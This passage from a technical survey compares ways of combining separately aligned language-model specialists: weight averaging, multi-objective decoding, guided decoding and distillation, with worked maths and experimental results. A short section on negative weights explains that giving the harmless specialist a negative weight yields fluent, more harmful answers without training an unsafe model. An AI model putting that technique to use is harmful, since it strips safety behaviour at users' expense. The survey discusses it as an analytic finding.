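If the coefficients α sum to one, task arithmetic is the same as averaging the specialists' parameters with those coefficients, but it also allows other sums. An equal average of five specialists keeps only a fifth of each one's change, which may be too little to preserve its skill. Coefficients of 0.5 would keep half of each change, but the merged model would probably move farther from the checkpoint, where the first-order argument is less reliable. A negative coefficient can remove a behaviour.

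TIES, short for trim, elect sign and merge, is meant to reduce interference between task vectors. It first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each parameter, it then adds up the positive and negative changes separately, keeps the sign with the larger total, and averages only the changes with that sign. Suppose three specialists changed a parameter by +0.4, +0.2 and −0.3. The positive changes have the larger total, so TIES drops the negative one and averages the other two to get +0.3, while a plain average of all three gives +0.1.

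Dropping the negative change makes sense if it is noise or a side effect of training for an unrelated skill. But with helpfulness and harmlessness, opposite signs may reflect the conflict between the objectives. TIES would then resolve the conflict separately for each parameter, and the result might not match how the user weights the two objectives.

Low-rank adapters create a further choice. An adapter changes a large matrix by the product of two small ones, BA. The developer can average the products of two specialists, which matches the formulas above, or average the B and A matrices separately. Separate averaging gives

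$$\tfrac14\big(B_1A_1+B_2A_2+B_1A_2+B_2A_1\big)$$

Each specialist's update appears at a quarter strength instead of half, along with two cross terms that neither run trained. If both runs continue from the same trained adapter and change it only slightly, the two kinds of average are nearly equal.

### The LLaMA-7B experiments

In their main language experiments, Rame and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the Alpaca instruction data and then trained adapters with PPO, changing only the reward between runs on the same task. For summaries of Reuters news and of Reddit posts, one reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. For Stack Exchange answers, film reviews and an assistant task, the reward models all scored whether a response was adequate but differed in architecture and training.

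On each task, the averages of two specialists scored above the straight line between the specialists' own scores, as linear mode connectivity requires. The front formed by these averages also passed through the point reached by a policy retrained on an equal mix of the rewards. On the assistant task, an equal average of four specialists also gave a reasonable compromise.

On the two summary tasks, the team retrained across the range of weightings, which allows a comparison of whole fronts. They measured hypervolume, defined here as the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better:

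| Task | Averaged specialists | Retrained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

Averaging left an area 8% larger on the news task and 1% smaller on the Reddit task. The units depend on the scale of each reward, so the numbers can't be compared between rows. They also have no margin of error, so the 1% difference could easily be noise. The language experiments took 4,000 GPU-hours in total, so repeating them with several random seeds would take a lot of compute.

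The averaged models still wrote fluent text. When two language models scored the summaries for perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, the averaged models scored between the two specialists. However, the responses were only 16 to 32 tokens long, and some of the published samples stop mid-sentence. Small shifts in token probabilities can accumulate little over such short responses, so the result may not hold for long answers or chains of reasoning.

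Rame and colleagues also estimated that a developer would need far more than two retrained policies to match two averaged specialists for a user whose preference could lie anywhere between the two rewards. Their estimate somewhat favours averaging because they drew the retrained weightings at random from a grid of eleven. A real developer would space the weightings evenly and so need fewer policies.

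Averaging compared better with retraining when the rewards were similar. The captioning tests used automatic scores for overlap with human captions as rewards. Averaging beat retraining by the most when two scores favoured the same kinds of caption, but retraining did better when one of them was METEOR, which conflicted with the other scores. Averaging also gave a better front than retraining for an image generator trained on two aesthetic rewards, but results worsened when the team added a reward for explicit content that was inversely correlated with image quality. The team expects less favourable results when rewards are fully antagonistic. In three of the five language tasks, the paired rewards were variations on one objective, so we can learn little from those results about trading off helpfulness against harmlessness.

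Averaging did less well in later comparisons with less similar objectives. On an assistant task with Llama-2-7B, Shi and colleagues found that mixing the specialists' predictions during generation beat averaging for every pair of objectives. Retraining beat mixing for harmlessness and humour, which implies it also beat averaging for that pair. On a safety task with DPO specialists, retraining was slightly better than mixing, which was generally better than averaging. In the reward-conditioned training experiments described earlier, retraining with PPO also consistently beat merged policies.

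### Personalized Soups and WARP

*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) applied weight averaging to users' tastes. The team defined six preferences in three opposing pairs: simple or expert language, brief or thorough answers, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. A simulated user picks one from each pair, which gives eight combinations. The team trained an adapter for each preference on Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model, using PPO with 10,000 prompts and GPT-4's judgements in place of human labels. To serve a user, they averaged the three adapters that matched the user's choices.

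The main baseline was a single policy that was given the three preferences in its prompt and trained on the average of their rewards across all eight combinations. It is closer to the conditioned models of the previous section than to a model retrained for one weighting. The test used 50 prompts for each combination, and a response won if it beat the other response on more of the three preferences than it lost.

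| Win rate | GPT-4 as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Merged policies, average against all other methods | 55.23% | 55.29% |
| Prompted policy, average against all other methods | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Merged policies against the prompted policy | 53.04% | 43.79% |

GPT-4 preferred the merged policies, while the human judges preferred the prompted policy. GPT-4's preference could be due to chance, because the standard error would be 2.5 points even if none of its 400 comparisons ended in a tie. The human preference was twice as large. GPT-4 had supplied the training labels, so the merged policies may have learned to match its preferences better than people's. The team also chose its training checkpoints by their average reward on the same 50 prompts, which can inflate the results.

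Merging had a clearer advantage when the set of preferences grew. Jang and colleagues added a sassy and a sarcastic tone, which raised the number of combinations from eight to 16. The merged approach needed two new adapters, while the prompted policy had to be retrained on all 16 combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the merged policies won 59.06% of the decided comparisons against the prompted policy. With ten pairs of preferences, a developer would need 20 specialists to cover 1,024 combinations by merging, though the prompted policy would not necessarily need 1,024 separate training runs.

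WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) uses averaging for a different trade-off, between a single reward and the KL divergence from the starting model. During training, the KL penalty pulls the policy toward a running average of its own recent parameters instead of a fixed checkpoint, so the policy can move farther because this average moves with it. The developer then merges several independently trained policies by spherical interpolation of their task vectors, which preserves length. For example, if two task vectors of length 1 are at right angles, a plain average multiplies each by 0.5 and gives a vector of length 0.71, while spherical interpolation multiplies each by 0.71 and gives a vector of length 1.

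Finally, the developer moves the merged model part of the way back toward the checkpoint, which reduces divergence but also lowers reward. A point on this path becomes the starting model for the next round. In tests with Google's Gemma models, this process gave higher reward at the same KL divergence. WARP is evidence that averaging can improve a policy, but it does not address how well averages balance competing objectives.

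### Two quadratic examples

Near its maximum, a smooth reward falls roughly in proportion to the squared distance from the best parameters, so quadratic rewards are a simple test of whether averaging finds the right policy. The curvature is the number that multiplies the squared distance, and the reward falls more steeply when it is higher.

Start with a model that has one parameter. The first specialist's reward is highest at 0 and has curvature 1, and the second's is highest at 1 and has curvature 4. If both rewards count equally, the cost of choosing θ is

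$$\tfrac12\,\theta^2+\tfrac12\cdot4\,(\theta-1)^2$$

Setting the slope to zero gives θ + 4(θ−1) = 0, so the best value is θ = 0.8. The coefficients on the two specialists are then 0.2 and 0.8, even though the rewards have equal weights. The loss is 0.4, compared with 0.625 for equal coefficients (θ = 0.5).

More generally, when each reward has the same curvature in every direction, the best coefficient for a specialist is proportional to its reward's weight times its curvature. With curvatures of 1 and 4, a user who gives the first reward 70% of the weight needs coefficients proportional to 0.7 × 1 and 0.3 × 4, or about 0.37 and 0.63. The less important objective gets the larger coefficient because moving the same distance from its optimum lowers its reward much more. An equal average is best for a user who gives the first reward 80% of the weight and the second 20%.

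An average is still optimal in this example, and a search over λ would find it. With two parameters, there may be no optimal average. For example, the specialists could be at (0, 0) and (1, 1), with curvatures of (1, 4) for the first objective and (4, 1) for the second. The first parameter should then be close to the second specialist's value of 1, because the second objective is more sensitive to it, while the second parameter should be close to 0, because the first objective is more sensitive to that one.

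| Parameters | Loss on first objective | Loss on second objective | Equally weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), first specialist | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| (1, 1), second specialist | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5), best average | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| (0.8, 0.2), best point | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Every average of the specialists lies on the diagonal between (0, 0) and (1, 1), because a single λ moves both parameters together. The best point is off that line, so no search over λ can find it, and it beats the best average on both objectives.

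Rame and colleagues derived a limit on how large this gap can be for two quadratic rewards. Let w be the weight on one objective, and let M be the largest ratio between the two objectives' curvatures for any single parameter. If each objective loses Δ at the other's specialist, then

$$\text{gap}\;\le\;\frac{w^2(1-w)^2(M-1)^2}{w(1-w)(M-1)^2+M}\;\Delta$$

The example has w = 0.5, M = 4 and Δ = 5, so the limit is 0.45. This equals the difference between 1.25 and 0.8, so the example is a worst case for a curvature ratio of 4. At equal weights, the limit is 2.8% of Δ for a ratio of 2, 9% for 4 and 17% for 10. It is zero if the curvatures are equal. The derivation assumes that the parameters do not interact in either reward, or that one change of coordinates removes the interactions from both.

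Giving each parameter its own coefficient would solve the two-parameter example. Some merging methods estimate these coefficients from the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in each parameter affects the model's predictions. Rame and colleagues call the combination promising but note that the Fisher information is hard to compute for networks with billions of parameters.

### A theorem against weight averaging

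The quadratic examples leave out the KL penalty and the structure of the network. In 2024, Shi and colleagues proved that averaging can also miss the optimum when both are included. With the KL penalty used in PPO and DPO, no average of the optimal specialists gives the optimal policy for the weighted reward for some networks, rewards and weightings. The result also covers many other penalties.

Their proof for the KL penalty uses a model with three possible responses. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, β is 1, and each of three rewards gives one point to a different response. The network has two layers with three neurons between them. In specialist i, the connections into neuron i and from it to response i have strength 1, and all others are zero. The network therefore gives response i a logit of 1 and the others a logit of 0, where logits are the scores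 it exponentiates and rescales into probabilities. Each specialist is exactly optimal for its own reward.

Averaging multiplies both connections of neuron i by λ_i. The signal passes through both of them, so response i gets a logit of λ_i² instead of λ_i. Now take weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 on the three rewards. The optimal policy needs logits of t, t + 1/3 and t + 2/3, where t can be any number because adding a constant to all logits changes nothing. To produce them, the coefficients would have to satisfy

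$$\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3=\sqrt{t}+\sqrt{t+\tfrac13}+\sqrt{t+\tfrac23}$$

A square cannot be negative, so t is at least 0 and the right-hand side is at least 1.39. The coefficients must sum to 1, so no average works.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not imply a large loss. In this example, the optimal policy gives the three responses probabilities of 23%, 32% and 45%. The best average, with coefficients of about 0, 0.3 and 0.7, gives them 27%, 29% and 44%. It achieves about 88% of the optimal policy's improvement over the reference policy, measured by reward minus the KL penalty.

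The failure also depends on how the specialists represent their policies. Suppose all three used the same neuron and differed only in its connections to the responses. They would behave exactly as before, but averaging would now give logits of λ_i, and setting λ equal to the weighting would produce the optimal policy. Shi and colleagues point out that averaging parameters is identical to averaging logits for any specialists that differ only in a final linear layer. Their method for combining models during generation is based on averaging logits.

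The theorem assumes that each specialist has reached its exact optimum, but not that training from a shared checkpoint would produce the parameters in the example. If both layers started at zero, the gradients would also be zero and no specialist could learn. Real specialists start from a trained network whose neurons already have roles.

### Why averaging can still work well

The KL penalty may explain much of the success. As the derivation of the exact solution showed, a policy's reward minus the penalty falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. Near the optimum, this divergence grows with the square of the change in parameters. The Fisher information sets the curvature, and it depends on the policy, not directly on the reward. If two specialists stay close together and use the same β, their penalised objectives therefore have nearly the same curvature.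 The ratio M is then close to 1, averaging comes close to the optimum, and the weighting itself is a good choice of λ.

This explanation fits the weaker results with conflicting rewards, which push the specialists farther apart. It is also a reason for caution when β is very small or when the specialists were trained with different penalties, because the curvatures may then differ widely. For the same reason, specialists from long reinforcement learning runs need their own tests.

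Averaging also cancels some of the noise in each run's parameters, which retraining does not. Rame and colleagues suggest that this is why averages sometimes beat retrained policies. In their image experiment, giving the second specialist a coefficient of 0.1 or 0.2 improved the score even on the first specialist's reward. Comparing an average with one retrained policy per weighting therefore mixes the effect of noise reduction with the effect of how the rewards are combined. A fairer comparison would average several retrained policies as well.

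The usual charts can also make averaging look better than it is. In the two-parameter example, the best average loses a quarter of Δ on each objective, whereas choosing a specialist at random loses half. The average therefore appears well above the straight line between the specialists, even though its loss is 56% higher than the optimum's. Comparing whole fronts also hides a mismatch between λ and the weighting. The averages can cover the same curve as the retrained policies even when a user who asks for 50/50 gets the model meant for 80/20.

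A developer can check for both problems by retraining one policy with equal weight on the two objectives, where the quadratic limit on the gap is largest. If that policy beats every average on both objectives, a search over λ will not close the gap. If one of the averages matches it on both, that average's λ is the one to use for a user who weights the objectives equally.

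## Mixing the policies' predictions during generation

Shi and colleagues proved that weight averaging can miss the best policy even when every specialist is perfect. They proposed combining the specialists' probabilities instead, a method they called multi-objective decoding (MOD). At each step, every specialist takes the prompt and the response so far as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A rule combines these probabilities and picks a token, which is added to the response before the next step. MOD needs no further training, and the weighting can change with every request.

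### From the exact solution to a product

The exact solution for specialist i is the reference policy multiplied by exp(r_i/β) and divided by Z_i. Raising each specialist's probability to the power of its weight and multiplying the results gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{w_i}\;=\;\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)^{\sum_i w_i}\,\exp\!\big(\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}$$

The weights sum to one, so the reference policy appears exactly once. The denominator is the same for every response. What remains is the exact solution for the weighted reward, so the optimal policy is

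$$\pi^*(y|x)\;\propto\;\prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{w_i}$$

The developer needs only the specialists' probabilities, not the reward models or the reference policy. The rule takes a weighted average of the specialists' log-probabilities, which amounts to averaging their logits with the same weights.

The derivation assumes that all specialists share one β. Suppose the helpful specialist had β = 0.1 and the harmless one β = 0.2, and a user wants 70/30. The plain product then multiplies the helpfulness reward by 0.7/0.1 = 7 and the harmlessness reward by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, so the user actually gets about 82/18. For specialists with penalties β_i and a desired penalty β, the correct rule is

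$$\pi^*\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\sum_i w_i\beta_i/\beta}\;\prod_i\pi_i^{\,w_i\beta_i/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, the exponents are 0.7 for the helpful specialist, 0.6 for the harmless one and −0.3 for the reference policy, so the reference policy must now run too. If the developer accepts β = 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.13, the reference policy is no longer needed and the exponents are about 0.54 and 0.46. Shi and colleagues point out that an earlier method, DeRa, changes a single policy's β after training by the same kind of rescaling.

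The specialists must also share a reference policy. If they started from different checkpoints, the product contains a blend of those checkpoints and is optimal for a penalty that keeps the model close to that blend. Penalties other than the usual KL divergence require other ways of combining the predictions. For example, if the direction of the KL divergence is reversed, a weighted harmonic mean replaces the product.

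### Multiplying and averaging

Suppose the two specialists assign these probabilities to three possible next tokens, and both objectives count equally:

| Token | Helpful specialist | Harmless specialist | Product rule | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

For token A, the product rule takes the square root of 0.6 × 0.1, which is 0.245. Token B gets 0.3 and token C gets 0.245, and dividing each value by the sum of all three gives the probabilities in the table. The product rule ranks B first, which has a moderate probability under both specialists, while the plain average ranks A and C higher, each of which is the most probable token under one specialist. If helpfulness gets more than about 61% of the weight, the product rule ranks A first instead.

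The choice between plain averaging and the product rule matters most when one specialist gives a response a probability near zero. Suppose the helpful specialist starts a dangerous answer with probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability 0.1, while the harmless specialist's probabilities are 0.001 and 0.999. Plain averaging starts the dangerous answer 45% of the time, and the product rule 9%.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, describe the product as consensus-seeking and the average as coverage-seeking. The product minimizes the weighted KL divergence from itself to the models, while the average minimizes the weighted divergence from the models to itself. Across several text generation tasks, they found that consensus-seeking rules such as the product consistently beat probability averaging.

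### Whole responses and single tokens

The derivation applies to the probabilities of whole responses, but MOD applies the product to one token at a time. The two can give different results even with perfect specialists.

Suppose both specialists start a response with a or b, each with probability 0.5. After a, the helpful specialist continues with x 90% of the time and y 10% of the time, and the harmless specialist does the reverse. After b, both always write z. With equal weights, the possible responses come out as follows:

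| Response | Helpful | Harmless | Square root of the product | Exact rule | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ax | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| ay | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| bz | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.50 |

The specialists agree about the opening, so the token-by-token rule gives a and b equal chances. But their probabilities for a depend on incompatible continuations. A specialist's probability for a token reflects how well its own objective would do if that specialist wrote the rest of the response. The mixed policy has to write a compromise instead, and after a, that compromise is worse for each objective than the continuation its own specialist would have written.

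The exact rule corrects for this by multiplying the chance of each opening by the sum of the products over its continuations. Here that sum is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 after a and 1 after b. The sum equals 1 only when the specialists agree on everything that follows, and it shrinks with each later disagreement. An opening followed by ten such disagreements would get a factor of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.006.

The gap reduces the penalised reward only slightly in the small example. The token-by-token policy's KL divergence from the exact one is 0.03, so its penalised reward is lower by 0.03β. In real text the gap can be large. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-2, a small early language model, the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and combined the predictions to find people who are both physicists and authors. They generated 200 completions and scored each with both rules. The token-by-token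 rule gave relatively high scores to generic phrases such as "a great guy", because their opening words fit either prompt, and relatively low scores to names such as Carl Sagan.

As a check, both sets of scores were compared with each completion's probability under a prompt that asks directly for a physicist and author. The whole-response scores correlated with these probabilities at 0.958, while the token-by-token scores correlated at 0.090, which is indistinguishable from zero. The experiment used one model with two prompts that rarely share an answer. Two specialists from a shared checkpoint usually agree on most tokens, so the gap between the two scoring methods is probably smaller for them.

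Sequential Monte Carlo can make token-by-token generation match the whole-response rule, but it takes more computation. It writes many partial responses in parallel and weights each one by the factor that the token-by-token rule omits. It periodically copies partial responses with high weights and drops those with low ones. In the small example, half of the partial responses would start with "a". After the next token, their weight falls to 0.6, and after resampling they make up 37.5% of all partial responses, the same share as under the whole-response rule. With 16 partial responses and two specialists, each step takes 32 model evaluations instead of two. Chan and colleagues found that using more partial responses can improve results. Their version works on bytes, so it can also combine models that split text into different tokens.

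MOD normally takes the highest-scoring token at each step instead of sampling. Shi and colleagues justify this with a theorem about complete responses. Under the product rule, a response's score increases with both its weighted reward and its probability under the reference policy. The top-scoring response therefore has the highest probability under the reference policy among all responses with at least the same weighted reward.

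Choosing token by token may not find that response. If both specialists assigned a probability of 0.52 to a in the example, MOD would start with a and end with a response about a third as likely as bz. Beam search, which keeps several of the best partial responses, would find bz with two beams. The published algorithm allows several beams, but the main experiments used one.

### Imperfect specialists

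Real specialists only approximate their optimal policies. Shi and colleagues proved a limit on how much this costs. Let L be the largest error in any specialist's log-probability for any response, and let C be an upper limit on the KL divergence from the reference policy to each specialist and to each optimal policy. The penalised reward of the mixed policy then falls short of the optimum, in units of β, by at most

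$$2\,e^{C}L$$

C is large when a specialist almost never does something the reference policy does often. If the reference policy answers half of all dangerous questions and the specialist answers one in 10,000, C is at least 3.9 and the limit is 100L. The KL penalty used in training measures divergence in the opposite direction, which is only 0.69 in this example, so a small penalty does not guarantee a small C.

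The factor e^C is unnecessary under these assumptions. If every specialist's log-probability is within L of the correct value, the weighted sum of log-probabilities is also within L of its correct value. The logarithm of the normalising constant is then within L too, so the loss is at most 2L.

Even this tighter limit is not very informative for long responses. If a specialist's probability is 1% too high at each of 500 tokens, L is about 5. L also covers responses that the policy almost never writes, and training gives the least information about those. The limit does show that small errors in the specialists cannot make the whole-response mixture collapse suddenly, but it does not cover the additional loss from choosing one token at a time.

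Shi and colleagues tested MOD on weak specialists, which they made by stopping DPO early on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained one each for helpfulness, complexity and verbosity, then graded the responses on those qualities plus correctness and coherence. With equal weights, MOD averaged 59.5 across the five scores, compared with 57.8 for weight averaging and 59.0 for the best specialist. MOD also beat weight averaging with three other penalties, but it scored below the best specialist with two of them. The tests used 200 prompts, and the researchers reported no margins of error.

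### The Llama-2-7B experiments

The main assistant experiment used three specialists, each trained with PPO from the same fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a reward for helpfulness, harmlessness or humour. Shi and colleagues report that MOD improved the overall reward by 12.8% over weight averaging when all three objectives counted equally. The full scores make the result look less impressive:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Equally weighted score |
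|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful specialist | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Harmless specialist | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Humorous specialist | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Weight averaging | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| MOD | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

The 12.8% is the increase from 0.39 to 0.44. Percentages mean little here because a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every score would leave all preferences unchanged but shrink the percentage gain to 3.6%.

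At equal weights, the humorous specialist alone scored higher than either combination. At each of the ten mixed weightings tested, at least one specialist had a higher weighted reward than both MOD and weight averaging. The combinations may still be better once the KL penalty is included, because a specialist can get a high reward by moving far from the reference policy. Shi and colleagues did not measure that distance for MOD, but offered sample responses as evidence that it had not moved far. Without the distances, the scores are not enough to determine which policy came closest to the penalised optimum.

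MOD had the higher weighted reward at seven of the ten weightings, and weight averaging did at the other three, all of which gave helpfulness at least 40% of the weight. At every weighting, MOD was more harmless and more humorous but less helpful. Searching over the exponents would probably improve both methods' scores. With exponents of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, MOD's equally weighted score rises to 0.65, and weight averaging with the same coefficients reaches 0.61.

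Comparisons with retraining used two objectives at a time and gave mixed results. Retraining with PPO balanced harmlessness and humour better than MOD did. On summaries of Reddit posts, with rewards for quality and faithfulness, MOD's front was generally above that of the retrained policies. Each PPO run took 18 hours on three workers, whether it trained a specialist or a policy for one weighting of the two rewards.

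### Other models and negative weights

MOD requires the specialists to share a tokenizer, but not an architecture or size. Shi and colleagues combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other tuned on general feedback. The three models do not share a reference policy, so the derivation does not cover this case.

With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture solved 45.1% of a set of programming problems, compared with 41.7% for the coding model alone. It scored 44 on school mathematics, above the coding model's 33 but below the general-feedback model's 49.5. With equal weights, the mixture solved only 22.0% of the programming problems, fewer than any of the three models alone. The mixture also used 33 billion parameters to generate each token, instead of 7 billion.

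The product rule still works with negative weights, provided they sum to one. MOD produced fluent but dangerous answers with the weights that broke the merged model, 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness. Its harmlessness score was −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the helpful specialist. Anyone who can run both specialists can therefore get more harmful answers by giving the harmless one a negative weight, without training an unsafe model.

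### Guiding a model that stays fixed

MOD takes a lot of compute when the specialists are large. One alternative is to train small specialists and transfer their changes to a large model. A tuned small model's probability for a response, divided by the untuned version's, is proportional to exp(r/β). Multiplying the large model's probabilities for whole responses by a weighted product of these ratios gives the large model's optimum for the weighted reward. This assumes that the small models learned the reward well on responses the large model would write.

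*GenARM* (2024) trains the small models for this purpose. It expresses a reward as a sum of log-probabilities, one for each token, so a small language model can score the next token before the response is finished, whereas ordinary reward models are reliable only on complete responses. With several objectives, the method multiplies the large model's probabilities by each small model's probabilities raised to the power of that model's weight divided by β. In a single-objective test judged by GPT-4, it performed about as well as DPO.

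Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, replaced the separate small models with one that takes the weighting as input. They argue that reward models trained without knowledge of each other can conflict when combined, so that the output no longer matches the requested weighting. Training them jointly addresses this, but all the objectives must then be known in advance. For three objectives, a 65-billion-parameter main model and 7-billion-parameter guides, the requirements are:

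| Method | Models to train | Parameters run per token | Memory for 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| One retrained model | One 65B per weighting | 65 billion | 130 GB |
| MOD | Three 65B | 195 billion | 390 GB |
| GenARM | Three 7B | 86 billion | 172 GB |
| PARM | One 7B | 72 billion | 144 GB |

*UniARM* (2026) proposes another unified reward model. *MAVIS* (2025) instead trains a value model for each objective to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished response. It adds the weighted predictions to the logits, evaluating only the tokens most likely under the reference policy. If each value model predicts reward as though its own objective will control the rest of the response, adding the predictions has the same limitation as MOD.

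In *Swiss-Knife*, Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and use interchangeable scorers to choose among candidate continuations. They normalise the scores within each batch of candidates, so rescaling a reward model does not change the effect of a 70/30 weighting. They report that their method achieved the best balance of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness among six decoding-time methods.

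### Protecting the worst-served objective

Sometimes nobody knows the right weighting, but no objective may fall too low. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, address this with a method called RMOD. It looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable weighting:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_w\;\lambda\sum_g w_g V_g(\pi)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

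V_g is the expected final reward for objective g if the reference policy writes the rest of the response after the next block of tokens. A larger λ weakens the KL penalty. Because the problem is concave in the policy and linear in the weights, the order of the maximum and minimum can be swapped. For fixed weights, the best policy then has the familiar exponential form. Substituting it back leaves a convex problem in the weights alone:

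$$w^*=\arg\min_w\;\log\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_g w_g V_g(z)\Big)\Big]$$

Here z is a possible next block. At the solution, all objectives with a positive weight have the same expected value, and any objective with zero weight has an expected value at least as high.

RMOD samples 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens from the reference policy, estimates each block's value for each objective, adjusts the objectives' weights in a few quick steps and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. Suppose three candidates have helpfulness and harmlessness values of (2, 0), (0.9, 0.9) and (0, 1.5). Equal weights would select the first candidate, which has a weighted value of 1. If λ is large, RMOD shifts the weights to about 0.43 and 0.57 and selects the second candidate, which has a weighted value of 0.9, compared with about 0.86 for the others.

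Son and colleagues tested RMOD with Gemma 2 2B on helpfulness and harmlessness, scoring each method on whichever objective it did worse on. RMOD scored 1.27, compared with 1.12 for the same block-by-block search with equal weights and 0.78 for a policy retrained with GRPO on an equal mix. MOD and weight averaging, both using GRPO specialists, scored below the equal-weight search at every weighting tested.

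The retrained policy had a KL divergence of 336 from the reference policy, which suggests heavy over-optimisation. If the specialists were as far from the reference policy, this was a poor test of MOD. When GPT-4o judged the responses, RMOD's worst-case win rate against the reference policy was 59.1%, compared with 57.6% for the equal-weight search. With 1,024 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

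### Latency and memory

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that MOD needs more memory but give no timings, and Son and colleagues did not time it either. Assuming the earlier figure of about 5 milliseconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100, three specialists running in turn on one GPU would need about 15 milliseconds per token, or 7.5 seconds for a 500-token response instead of 2.5 for one model. Running each specialist on its own GPU would reduce this to slightly over 5 milliseconds per token, but uses three GPUs.

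Memory limits how many responses a GPU can generate at once. One model leaves 64 of the H100's 80 gigabytes for the attention records of earlier tokens, enough for about 980 responses of 500 tokens each. Three models leave 32 gigabytes and need three sets of records per response, so the GPU can hold about 160 responses, a sixth as many.

Shi and colleagues recommend low-rank adapters, which reduce this burden by letting the specialists share one copy of the main weights. The GPU can then process all three predictions as a batch. When few users are active, reading the weights takes most of the time, so a response takes only slightly longer than with one model. With many users, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, and the GPU serves about a third as many tokens as it would with one model. Each specialist still needs its own key-value cache, because the adapters change what the attention layers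 store.

The block-by-block methods are slower for a different reason, since they write many candidates and discard most of them. On an A100, Son and colleagues measured these times per 100 tokens:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| RMOD, 16 candidate blocks | 3.28 |
| Fixed-weight block search, 16 candidate blocks | 3.14 |
| Best of 16 complete responses | 1.00 |
| One response from a single model | 0.32 |

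Finding the worst-case weights adds less than 5% to the time of the fixed-weight search, but both searches take about ten times as long as ordinary generation. Son and colleagues also fine-tuned a single model on RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts. That model scored 1.00 on the worse objective, between the scores of RMOD and the retrained policy, and it generates text in 0.32 seconds, the same time as ordinary generation.

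## Distilling several policies into one

Mixing specialists during generation takes extra compute for every response. Distillation instead combines them in one further training run, which produces a single model that answers at normal speed. In 2026, several developers used multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the specialists act as teachers and one student learns to match each teacher in that teacher's domain.

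### One training step

Each step has four parts:

1. The developer draws a batch of prompts, each labelled with a domain such as mathematics or coding.
2. The student writes a response to each prompt.
3. The label selects one specialist, which reads the student's response in a single pass and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities toward the specialist's at each of those positions.

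With k(x) for the specialist that covers prompt x, the student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{k(x)}(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Suppose the student gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.63, and the update mainly lowers the first token's probability and raises the second's.

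"On-policy" means the student trains on text it generated itself. If it makes an algebra mistake in the third line of a solution, the teacher's probabilities for the fourth line show how to continue from there. A student trained only on the teacher's solutions rarely encounters such mistakes in training, so its errors can accumulate when it generates text on its own.

### Why it takes less compute than reinforcement learning

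Distillation takes 10N FLOPs per token by the earlier count: 2N to generate the token, 2N for the teacher's pass and 6N for the update. Reinforcement learning with a unit test and no critic takes about the same per token, so distillation saves compute only because it needs fewer responses.

A unit test returns one number for a whole response, so it does not show where a 5,000-token solution went wrong. If every response in a GRPO group gets the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A teacher provides a target at all 5,000 positions, and one response per prompt is enough.

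Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Open-MOPD*, give settings for both stages with a 3-billion-parameter model. Their mathematics and coding specialists each trained for 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. The instruction-following specialist trained for 3,000 steps with eight responses per prompt. Training all three took about 7.2 million responses, not counting groups discarded during training. Distillation used 1,024 prompts per step, so 300 steps with one response per prompt would take about 307,000 responses, or 4% as many. Each distillation step took about 1,300 seconds on eight A100 GPUs, so 300 steps would take about 870 GPU-hours.

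Averaging weights takes much less compute still. Distilling into an 8-billion-parameter model takes 80 billion operations for each token, more than three times as many as averaging two such models takes in total.

### Released models

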